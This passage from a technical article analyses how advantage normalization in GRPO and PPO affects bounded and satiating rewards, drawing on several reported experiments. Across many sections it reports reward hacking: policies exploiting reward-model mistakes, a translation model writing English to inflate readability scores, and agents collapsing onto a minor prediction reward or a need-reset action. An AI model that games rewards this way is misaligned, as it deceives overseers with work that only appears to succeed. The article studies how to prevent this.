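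The success rate in a mixed group is also a biased estimate of how hard the prompt is. At a true success rate of 99 percent, nearly every mixed group of eight contains seven successes, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.38 instead of the 0.10 that the true rate would give. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without removing it. Correct answers get too little credit on hard prompts and too much on very easy ones.

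Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the difficulty bias using 215,608 mathematics problems, each attempted 64 times by a Llama model. With very large groups, the problems the model solved less than 10 or more than 90 percent of the time would supply 24.7 percent of the total gradient under GRPO, and 13.9 percent without the division by the group's standard deviation. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0 and 14.3 percent. The bias is therefore modest at common group sizes on this kind of data.

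The simulation gave each of 6,000 prompts its own one-weight policy. After 150 steps, the success rate on the initially hardest quarter of the prompts averaged 99 percent with division by $\sigma$ and 88 percent without it. Some of that gap may only reflect slower learning, because $\sigma$ is never above 0.5 and removing the division at least halves every update at the same learning rate. In a real model, prompts share weights, so larger updates from hard prompts could worsen performance on others.

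### Choosing a different curve over success rates

Thrampoulidis and colleagues start with the function $F$ of the success rate that a designer wants to optimize. They then multiply each GRPO advantage by $F'(\hat{p})\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of correct answers in the group. Choosing $F(p) = p$ cancels GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying the advantages by $1-\hat{p}$ corresponds to $F(p) = \arcsin\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which levels off as the success rate approaches 100 percent. They note that the prioritized sampling used for Kimi 1.5 is effectively equivalent to this weighting.

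Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, compare GRPO's weight with that of MaxRL, a method that maximizes the average of $\log p$. In the large-group limit, the weights are:

| Success rate | Mean subtraction only | GRPO | GRPO times $1-p$ | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 4.59 | 4.36 | 20 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.33 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.05 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

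Only the column with the factor $1-p$ gives little weight to improving a success rate that is already 99 percent. MaxRL reduces the weight of easy prompts relative to hard ones, but still gives each added point of success a weight of at least 1. Sun and colleagues propose weighting each prompt by how its success rate ranks among all the prompts, and report that this consistently outperforms GRPO. That may be a good way to raise test scores, but a weight based on rank can't represent a fixed success rate that counts as good enough.

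These formulas cover only rewards of 0 and 1. For a graded reward such as $u(x) = 1 - \exp(-x)$, subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation is enough to restore satiation between prompts. A group of reviews that find 9 to 12 faults then contributes about 3,000 times less to the update than a group that finds 1 to 4, and this ratio holds as long as both kinds of group are in the same batch.

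### Adding rewards together before normalizing

Designers often add several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) object to normalizing the sum. Suppose a group contains two rollouts, and each of two rewards can be 0 or 1. The rollouts' totals could be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, and GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in all three cases. Liu and colleagues think totals of 0 and 2 should produce a stronger signal than 0 and 1, because a rollout with a total of 2 satisfied both requirements.

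GDPO normalizes each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalizes the sums over the batch. Before the batch normalization, a group with reward totals of 0 and 1 gets advantages of ±0.71, and a group with totals of 0 and 2 gets ±1.41. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation also separates these cases, giving ±0.5 and ±1.

Liu and colleagues argue for GDPO by counting how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. But a method that produces more distinct sets doesn't necessarily match the designer's intentions more closely, and one of their examples is wrong. They say GDPO gives non-zero advantages when three rollouts have first rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and second rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a total of 1 each. The second reward is always 1 minus the first, so the two normalized rewards cancel exactly, leaving every advantage at zero.

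The experimental evidence is better. Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen models to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. They used four rollouts per question and averaged the results over five runs. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, these were:

| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
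| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO improved the 3-billion-parameter model less, raising accuracy from 39.2 to 40.9 percent and the format score from 81.6 to 82.2 percent.

Liu and colleagues treat the zero as a sign that removing the division can make training unstable. The reward weights may explain it more specifically. The correctness reward covers a range six times as wide as the format reward. When the four rollouts are equally correct and differ only in format, GRPO's division scales that small difference up to advantages of the usual size. Without the division, the difference stays small next to the differences in correctness on other prompts. If this is what happened, the unnormalized version kept the reward function's weights, which were a poor choice for teaching format. Anyone who removes the division has to check the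 relative sizes of the terms, because the division may have been compensating for a mistake in them.

### Accuracy against length

On mathematics, Liu and colleagues added a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a reward of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the results on the AIME competition problems:

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit, GRPO | Over the limit, GDPO |
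|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GRPO and GDPO both made answers much shorter but lost some accuracy, and GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO. The methods were closer on easier tests, where GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate.

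Liu and colleagues then tried to prioritize accuracy by giving length less weight. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect with either method, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit. They attribute the weak effect to length being much easier to learn than accuracy. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation probably contributes too. If every answer in a group is correct, only the length reward varies, and a weight of 0.25 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1.

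Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent under GDPO and from 50.2 to 53.3 percent under GRPO, although more answers then exceeded the length limit. Without this condition, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both total 1 when the two rewards have equal weights. The condition lowers the short wrong answer's total to 0. This changes the ranking of outcomes, and dividing all the totals in a group by the same positive number preserves the new ranking.

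### Why separate normalization undoes satiation

GDPO helps a model learn small reward terms, which is a problem when the designer made a term small on purpose. Suppose the reviewer's reward is $u(x)$ plus a clarity score. Four reviews find 9, 10, 11 and 12 faults, and their clarity scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The clarity scores have a standard deviation of 1, while the satiated term, $u(x)$, has a standard deviation of about 0.00005.

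| Faults found | Clarity score | Advantage, sum first (GRPO) | Advantage, terms normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.65 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 11 | −1 | −1.00 | −0.32 |
| 12 | −1 | −1.00 | −0.09 |

If the code adds the terms before normalizing, only clarity matters, as the designer intended, since nine faults are already enough. Normalizing each term separately restores the satiated term to full weight, so training discourages the clear review with nine faults. GDPO's batch normalization doesn't change the signs of the advantages, because they already average zero in each group.

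Summing the reward terms before normalizing therefore lets satiation work in GRPO as long as another term still varies. If all four reviews were equally clear, they would differ only in fault count, and GRPO would scale that difference up to full size.

Ichihara and colleagues recommend normalizing each reward term separately, in a method called MO-GRPO that is like GDPO without the final batch step. They prove that if the terms are uncorrelated and the group is very large, each term's correlation with the GRPO advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If a satiated term has a standard deviation of 0.00005 and the other term has a standard deviation of 1, the satiated term's correlation is about 0.00005. Under MO-GRPO, two uncorrelated terms each have a correlation of 0.71.

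The MO-GRPO translation experiments show why giving reward terms equal influence can be attractive. Models were trained to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model learned to raise its readability score by writing in English. A judge model preferred its output to the original model's only 35.6 percent of the time, compared with 68.8 percent for the version trained with MO-GRPO. With Chinese as the target language, 68.7 percent of outputs were not in Chinese under GRPO, and 70.7 percent were not when GRPO's division by the standard deviation was removed, compared with 5.6 percent under MO-GRPO. Removing the division did improve the judge's ratings of all three models for Japanese, although the judge still preferred the Llama version to the original model only 42.6 percent of the time. For Chinese, the Llama model's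 rating fell from 33.2 to 28.3 percent. Removing the division doesn't change the relative sizes of the terms within a group, so one term can still dominate.

These failures happened because readability scores varied more than accuracy scores, not because anyone chose to value readability more. Under GRPO, a penalty for writing in the wrong language reduced non-Chinese outputs to 1.2 percent and brought quality close to MO-GRPO's.

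Ichihara and colleagues also tested a fixed mean and standard deviation for each reward, estimated once from older translation data. This too stopped the policy from exploiting readability, though MO-GRPO did slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale for each reward matters more than normalizing in every group. This difference is important for a satiating reward because a fixed divisor corrects mismatched units and still lets the term shrink as the policy improves. The estimate needs an extra pass over representative data, and Ichihara and colleagues warn that statistics from a different domain can make learning unstable.

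Giving two conflicting rewards equal influence can also stop a model from learning. On a general instruction-following task, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. MO-GRPO left a Qwen model's scores almost unchanged, with a reward-model score of 5.51 compared with 5.55 before training. GRPO raised that score to 5.81 but did worse on length. Ichihara and colleagues consider staying near the original model correct here, but acknowledge that equal weights are unsuitable when one goal should take priority over another, such as safety over style. Both GDPO and MO-GRPO can use explicit weights on the normalized terms, but a constant weight can't reduce a term's influence as its goal is met.

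*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sum of the rewards and changes only the divisor, which it computes from the correlations between the terms instead of their sizes. When only one reward varies, the divisor is 1, so the method only subtracts the mean. In the example with clarity scores, the satiated term stays negligible, but its correlation with clarity still changes the divisor and makes the whole group's advantages about 1.6 times larger. Two terms that move in exactly opposite directions are a risk because they give a divisor of nearly zero.

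Hu and colleagues trained four coding models with seven reward terms and compared average pass rates on four benchmarks. Their method beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO on the three smaller models and 1.6 points ahead on the largest, so GDPO's gains on tool calling may not extend to other tasks.

### Reward scale against the KL penalty

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy maximizes its average reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model. For a prompt $q$, the best policy gives response $o$ the probability

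$$\pi(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z_q}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(o \mid q)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z_q$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A designer can therefore use reward differences to specify how far the policy should move, and a satiated reward difference leaves the policy close to the reference.

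GRPO breaks this link by dividing the reward and not the penalty. Vojnovic and Yun derive its stationary policies, the ones that further training would leave unchanged, ignoring the limit on probability ratios. With very large groups, every response that keeps a positive probability satisfies

$$\left(1 - \frac{r(o \mid q) - \bar{r}}{\beta\,\sigma}\right)\pi(o \mid q) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q),$$

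where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the policy itself. The effective penalty coefficient is $\beta\sigma$, so it shrinks along with the rewards. At $\beta = 0.04$, Hugging Face's default when Vojnovic and Yun wrote, the effective coefficient is about 0.005 for a policy whose reviews find 1 to 4 faults equally often. For one whose reviews find 9 to 12 it is about 0.000002.

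If only two responses are possible, the size of the reward gap between them has no effect. Let $d$ be the gap and $x$ the probability of the better response. That response's reward is $d(1-x)$ above the mean, and the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{x(1-x)}$, so $d$ cancels when the first is divided by the second. The table gives the final probability of the better response when the reference model gives each response a probability of 50 percent and $\beta$ is 0.04.

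| Choice | Reward gap | RLHF optimum | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 faults or 9 | 0.00012 | 50.07% | 99.96% | 98.0% |
| 4 faults or 1 | 0.35 | 99.98% | 99.96% | 98.0% |
| Safe action or disaster | 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99.96% | 98.0% |

In RLHF, the choice between finding nine faults and finding twelve depends mostly on the reference model, because their rewards are almost equal. In GRPO, it depends almost entirely on the reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also weakens large penalties. The disaster is practically impossible at the RLHF optimum, but GRPO with groups of two gives it a probability of 2 percent, the same as finding nine faults instead of twelve.

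The form of GRPO's penalty contributes to that last result. Vojnovic and Yun show that at a stationary policy, the penalty's gradient matches that of the KL divergence taken in the reverse direction, from the reference model to the policy. This penalizes the policy heavily for nearly eliminating a response that the reference model often gives. As a bad response's reward falls, GRPO reduces its probability much more gradually than the RLHF formula, which reduces it exponentially.

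Removing the division by the standard deviation restores most of the RLHF trade-off. The reward term becomes the expected reward, multiplied by $1 - 1/G$ and shifted by a constant. With groups of eight, the choice between 12 and 9 faults settles at 50.06 percent, almost exactly the RLHF value. The KL term is still reversed, but Vojnovic and Yun show that multiplying each penalty by the ratio of new to old probability corrects it. With both changes, the stationary policy has the RLHF form.

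When PPO code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before batch normalization, the normalization divides both by the same number, so their ratio stays as the designer set it.

Many training runs have no such ratio to preserve because they set $\beta$ to zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* does this, arguing that a rule-based checker, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves. That is reasonable when the checker compares a final answer with a known solution, but less safe when its rules can be exploited, for example if it counts a fault again when the review rephrases it. Without a KL penalty or a competing reward term, even a satiated reward that is not divided by the standard deviation still scores twelve faults above nine. The small difference in reward slows the policy's move towards more faults but does not stop it.

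## What happened when bounded rewards were trained

Fu, Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of bounded and unbounded rewards in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained language models on either the raw score from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, or a version of that score that levels off. A language model trained on a reward model's score for long enough can learn to *reward hack*, which means exploiting the reward model's mistakes so that the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

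### A sigmoid on the reward model's score

Let $r$ be the score of the policy's answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, which comes from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With $x = r - r_{\text{ref}}$, the bounded reward is

$$\text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-x)}.$$

An answer that scores the same as the reference earns a reward of 0.5. An answer that scores one point higher earns 0.731, four points higher 0.982 and five points higher 0.993. The curve is steepest at $x = 0$, where training begins. Under the usual statistical model of preferences, the reward is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that the policy's answer is better than the reference. Fu and colleagues averaged the reward over ten reference answers, but found that one was enough.

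The main experiment used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, for one pass through about 33,000 examples from the UltraFeedback Binarized dataset. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, and scored each policy's answers on MT-Bench from 0 to 10.

| Reward | Win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
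| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.6 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Rescaled by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 1.3 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.1 |

The policy trained on the raw score lost almost every comparison. When a user asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace, it replied with "architectural mosaics" and "aeronautical nebulae".

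Clipping failed too, even though a clipped reward is bounded at any given moment. Its limits follow the running mean, so they move up as scores rise, and no fixed score ever counts as good enough. When Fu and colleagues instead trained on a reward with a fixed cap, $\min(r, 5)$, the policy hacked the reward much less.

In the first pass through the data, rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum raised the win rate almost as much as the sigmoid did. This rescaling has no curvature, because it is affine at any given moment, so most of the first-pass improvement didn't require satiation. In a second pass, the win rate fell under this rescaling but stayed high with the sigmoid.

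### Why batch normalization did not cancel the sigmoid

The PPO code in this experiment also normalized advantages over each batch. If only the ranking of answers had affected the policy, training with the sigmoid, which preserves that ranking, would have produced much the same result as training with the raw score. The gap between 70.8 and 0.1 percent is strong evidence that more than the ranking affects the policy in PPO.

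Fu and colleagues also tested a steeper sigmoid shifted to the right, $\text{sigmoid}(3(x-3))$, which has the same bounds and ranking. It is nearly flat where training begins and then rises abruptly. The policy improved more slowly at first and hacked the reward later, so the curvature must have affected training.

The KL penalty is one way the reward's curvature can still affect training after batch normalization. This code subtracts the penalty from the shaped reward with a coefficient of 0.005. Going from four to five points above the reference adds 1 to the raw score, so the policy could raise an answer's log-probability by up to 200 relative to the reference model before the penalty cancelled the gain. Under the sigmoid, the same step adds only 0.011, which the penalty cancels at an increase of about 2.3. Batch normalization preserves the ratio of reward to penalty, so the penalty still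 outweighs further gains once the reward is satiated.

This could also explain why one affine rescaling worked and the other failed. Dividing by the full range of scores gives smaller rewards than dividing by their standard deviation, so the same KL coefficient restrains the policy more. In a separate test, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score and improved the win rate.

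Fu and colleagues attribute the benefit of bounded rewards mainly to their effect on the critic. They argue that large rewards make returns vary more and so harder to predict, and that the critic's errors then make the advantages unstable. In their runs, the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with the sigmoid. Part of that drop comes only from the smaller reward scale, because dividing every reward by ten divides squared errors by a hundred.

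They also prove that the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, but at their $\gamma$ of 0.999 this limit is one million. A simpler and stronger argument is that a single reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so without the KL penalty the return could not vary much.

### The same reward with A2C and GRPO

Fu and colleagues then compared the raw score and the sigmoid on four models and three algorithms, using about 43,000 examples from HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. Like PPO, A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a critic, but their version neither normalizes advantages nor limits probability ratios. Their GRPO code used groups of five and divided advantages by each group's standard deviation. GPT-5-nano judged the comparisons used to calculate win rates. On a sample of 200 comparisons, two of the paper's authors each agreed with it about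 75 percent of the time and agreed with each other 78 percent of the time.

| Model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw declines, sigmoid keeps improving | Raw falls to 0.40, sigmoid stays near 0.74 | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Raw falls to 0, sigmoid stable | Raw falls from about 0.5 to 0, sigmoid stable | Both decline slightly late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | Raw collapses, sigmoid stays above 0.6 | Both stable | Raw falls from 0.68 to 0.52, sigmoid ends near 0.62 |
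| Qwen3-4B | Both improve | Both stable, little improvement | Raw ends at 0.84, sigmoid at 0.81 |

The sigmoid prevented failures on both Gemma models with both A2C and PPO, but on Llama it helped only with PPO. These results don't fit the hypothesis that batch normalization removed the sigmoid's benefit, because the sigmoid should then have helped with A2C and not with PPO.

With GRPO, the sigmoid clearly helped only on Llama, and even there the win rate fell. Fu and colleagues regard this as support for their explanation, since GRPO has no critic to stabilize. The division by the group's standard deviation is another reason to expect a smaller benefit. Far above the reference, the sigmoid nearly matches the code reviewer's $1-\exp(-x)$, and here too the division stops the updates from weakening as the whole group improves.

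The study cannot separate these explanations, because switching from PPO to GRPO both removes the critic and adds the division. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. On Llama, GRPO's learning rate was also ten times PPO's. Finally, the raw score did less damage with GRPO than with PPO, so there was less damage for the sigmoid to prevent.

The sigmoid did more to keep a good policy from degrading than to produce a better one. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it had a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. On Llama, direct preference optimization, which learns from preference data without a reward model, reached a win rate of about 0.74, higher than either GRPO run.

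### Separating the critic from the division

A better test would train on the raw score and the sigmoid in four set-ups, covering every combination of critic or group baseline, with and without division by each prompt's standard deviation. The KL penalty should be in the same place in all four. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) supplies the combination that the study lacks, with no critic and no division. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) its advantage appears as

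$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j,$$

which is the reward minus the group mean, multiplied by $G/(G-1)$. If the sigmoid works by stabilizing the critic, it should help RLOO no more than it helps GRPO. If the division is what weakens it, it should help RLOO considerably more. An indirect hint comes from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), where GRPO with a similar kind of learned reward produced better and more varied answers without the division, but that experiment did not compare bounded and unbounded scores.

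The closest existing test uses a different bounded reward. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, with a reward of 10 for success. The agents also received a small reward at every step for getting better at predicting their next observation. If $\Phi_t$ is the accuracy of the prediction at step $t$, between 0 and 1, these rewards add up to

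$$\sum_t 0.1\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}) = 0.1\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_0) \le 0.1.$$

Over a whole episode, the reward for accurate predictions could total at most a hundredth of the reward for success. Yet with GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter agent's final success rate was 1.0 percent with the prediction reward and 49.5 percent without it. The agent learned to stay in predictable situations until time ran out.

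Wang traces this collapse to groups in which every attempt failed. In those groups, only the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions still varied. The code normalized over all the steps of four attempts, up to 200 values, and the division raised advantages from about 0.1 to between 5 and 9. Making the prediction reward ten times smaller did not prevent the collapse. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that the division likewise cancels any multiplier that all the responses to a prompt share, so it applies its own multiplier afterward. When Wang removed only the division, the agent succeeded 51.6 percent of the time.

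Wang also tried the prediction reward with other algorithms. PPO had a success rate of 37.5 percent with it. RLOO scored 40.6 percent with it and 44.8 percent without it. REINFORCE++, which divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch, scored 48.4 percent with it and 55.2 percent without it. GiGPO, which compares individual steps but still divides by a standard deviation within each group, collapsed. Only algorithms that divide within groups collapsed, so the lack of a critic doesn't explain the collapses.

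These comparisons used one run per algorithm and only Qwen3 models. They show that dividing within groups can cancel a limit on total reward, so the division could plausibly explain why the sigmoid had a weaker effect in GRPO. They don't confirm that explanation, because Wang's reward was a minor addition to the task reward, whereas the sigmoid bounded the main reward.

### A satiation reward that the agent could reset

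Metoyer trained PPO agents on a reward with the same cancelling sum in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor it must use a key to reach a ball. The agent has three needs, for seeing new views, grasping objects and opening doors. Each need $h_k$ starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The agent's drive and its satiation reward are

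$$D(h) = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2, \qquad r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}).$$

Because the needs are squared, the same reduction earns less reward when a need is smaller. Lowering a need from 0.5 to 0.4 earns 0.09, and lowering it from 0.1 to 0 earns 0.01. The rewards over an episode add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so their total can never exceed 0.75. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) also rewards its agents in proportion to the drop in drive.

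Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Completing the task still earned a separate reward of up to 1. The table shows how many of 20 runs learned each task:

| Task and growth of needs per step | Advantage normalization | Without reset | With reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | On | 20 | 1 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | On | 11 | 1 |
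| DoorKey, 1/40 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | On | 20 | 0 |

The DoorKey agents with the reset usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent of episodes. Their choices stayed close to random. They pressed the reset on 6 to 27 percent of steps, compared with 14 percent for a purely random policy. Metoyer therefore describes them as failing to learn the task, which is more accurate than saying they learned to tamper.

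The reward function did not favour this behaviour. An episode that never completes the task can earn at most 0.75, however often the agent presses the reset. Metoyer searched 200 layouts of each task and for every layout found a solution that earns at least 1.46 with one or two presses. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7. These calculations came after the experiments and assume that the agent can see the whole grid, but the trained agents saw only a 7 × 7 area.

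Metoyer suggests that an almost random policy already collects nearly all of the 0.75, so the agent mostly learns when to press from further satiation rewards, which obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiments did not test this explanation. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, all 20 DoorKey runs succeeded, but a penalty of 0.01 prevented failure in only a few. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1. This was one of the nine hypotheses, out of 23, that failed. Most were fixed in writing before the relevant runs, although the recorded times are Metoyer's own.

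The main experiments normalized advantages within minibatches of 512 steps. The agents with the reset in the table failed with or without this normalization, so normalization cannot be the only cause of their failure.

Normalization did affect a second problem in DoorKey, where some agents without the reset repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again to relieve the need to grasp. With needs growing by 1/40 per step, this happened in 9 of 20 runs with normalization and in none without it. The behaviour did not increase the agents' total reward, because the other two needs stayed high. When Metoyer replaced the satiation reward with an unlimited bonus for the same events, all 20 agents exploited it with normalization off. Without normalization, then, agents kept repeating pick-ups only when doing so increased their total reward. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that normalization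 can weaken a bounded reward in PPO. However, persistent repetition did not occur in KeyCorridor, and normalization helped agents trained on the task reward alone in DoorKey, where 11 of 20 runs learned the task with it and none did without it.

### Rewards based on comparisons

Another way to bound a reward is to use the fraction of comparisons an output wins. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for image generators, using a model to compare each image with the others in its group. The paper attributes reward hacking to groups of similar images with nearly equal scores, where GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation turns tiny differences into large advantages.

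If those judgements are consistent, the rewards in a group of four are always 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so every such group gets the same four advantages, which by design depend only on rank. *Pref-GRPO* reports less reward hacking and a 5.84 percent overall gain on its own benchmark. But near-identical images still get full-size advantages, so the improvement must come from better ordering or more even spacing rather than from smaller updates.

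*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment in which an AI judge chose between two solutions, and the winner received a reward of 1 and the loser 0. The policy hacked this reward faster than it did when the judge assessed one solution at a time. The comparisons trained the policy more efficiently toward what the judge liked, and the judge often preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

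## Choosing settings that keep the shape, and testing them

A designer should choose the normalization before training starts, because a later correction may not work. Wang resumed training an agent that had collapsed under the prediction reward, this time without dividing by the group's standard deviation. The agent still failed every task at all 11 later checkpoints.

### Deciding which part of the shape matters

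Few designs need all four of level, scale, curvature and stakes, and the settings get simpler with each one the designer can give up.

The absolute level of the per-step reward matters only if the policy can change how long an episode lasts. In GRPO, a fixed penalty per step still affects training if the code adds up each rollout's rewards before subtracting the group mean, because longer rollouts then have lower totals. The penalty cancels out if the code instead subtracts the mean from the reward at each step.

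Scale matters mainly when something outside the reward competes with it, such as a KL penalty or a bonus for varied answers.

Curvature in the reward can serve two purposes. It can make the second fault found count for less than the first when the code compares reviews of the same program. Ordinary GRPO already preserves this effect if the group contains at least three different rewards. Curvature can also make the pressure to find more faults fade as the reviewer improves, but this requires either removing GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation or putting a hard cap on the reward. Preserving differences in stakes between prompts also requires a change to GRPO, because all prompts must share one divisor.

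### Changing the ranking or adding a hard cap

A preference is safest when the designer can express it in the ranking of responses. Suppose the code reviewer's programmers want short lists. Subtracting 0.01 for each fault listed makes the reward $u(x) - 0.01x$, which peaks at five faults because a sixth adds only 0.004 to $u$. GRPO then gives reviews that find 9, 10, 11 and 12 faults advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training moves toward shorter lists under any of the usual normalizations.

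The drawback is that the reviewer learns to leave out real faults. A designer who merely doesn't care about the sixth fault should use a hard cap instead, so that extra faults neither raise nor lower the reward.

A hard cap needs no change to the training code, but it leaves some groups with no reward signal. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a model on problems it never solved. The policy loss stayed at zero, the KL penalty alone changed the model, and the length of its shortest responses collapsed. On easy problems, the policy loss fell to zero once accuracy reached 100 percent. They regard this as a defect of GRPO, but a designer who sets a cap intends the loss to be zero there. Even so, a KL penalty would still pull the reviewer back toward a reference model that may find fewer faults.

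The other weakness of a cap is that any small bonus breaks the ties and gets full-size advantages. Applying the cap to the total reward avoids this, as does skipping every group whose main reward is tied. Wang tried a similar filter, dropping groups in which every attempt had failed, which discarded 23 to 77 percent of the samples at each step. In a final evaluation on 140 games, the agent trained with this filter succeeded 40.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent without it and 52.9 percent when Wang removed the division instead.

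### Removing or replacing the divisor

Subtracting only the group mean keeps the curvature and the stakes. It also keeps any mistakes in the relative sizes of the reward terms, as in the GDPO experiment where the format score fell to zero. A single outlier can also dominate the batch, since nothing limits its advantage.

Dividing by a fixed constant has the same effect on shape and puts the advantages in a convenient range. The constant could be the average group standard deviation in the first few batches, which is 0.137 for reviews that find 1 to 4 faults. The code must not update the constant after that, because the divisor would shrink with the rewards and undo the satiation.

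A simpler change is to raise the constant that prevents division by zero. With a value of 0.05, the group that finds 1 to 4 faults keeps 73 percent of its usual advantage, and the group that finds 9 to 12 keeps 0.09 percent. This restores a ratio of about 800 to 1 between their advantages, compared with about 3,000 to 1 in the reward function. The right value depends on the reward's scale.

Dividing by the spread of the whole batch preserves the relative sizes of advantages within the batch but magnifies small advantages late in training, as Qi and colleagues saw in their experiments.

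A reasonable starting point for PPO is to keep the reward scaling, check that the clip at ten standard deviations never takes effect, and switch off advantage normalization. A reasonable starting point for DQN is to switch off both reward clipping and error clipping, and use Pop-Art to control the size of the updates.

### A risk-sensitive transform of the advantages

A designer can also leave the reward alone and bend the advantages. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, do this in a method called RS-GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation and computes

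$$A_i = \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{e^{\kappa r_i}}{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j e^{\kappa r_j}} - 1\right).$$

They write $\beta$ for $\kappa$, but this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, the formula reduces to the reward minus the group mean. A positive $\kappa$ gives more weight to the best outcomes, and a negative $\kappa$ gives more weight to the worst.

Jiang and colleagues wanted more exploration, so they tested only positive values of $\kappa$. Their first test was a choice among 100 options, starting with a policy concentrated on an option worth 0.6. The policy found the option worth 1 when $\kappa$ was at least 4, but stayed on the original option with ordinary updates. They then trained five language models on mathematics. Compared with GRPO, the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose by about 4 percentage points on average, and single-attempt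 accuracy held steady or improved. They recommend $\kappa = 2$ because larger values slow learning.

For rewards of 0 and 1, Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*, prove that the transform only reweights prompts. It multiplies the mean-centred advantages by

$$\frac{e^{\kappa}-1}{\kappa\,(1-p+p\,e^{\kappa})},$$

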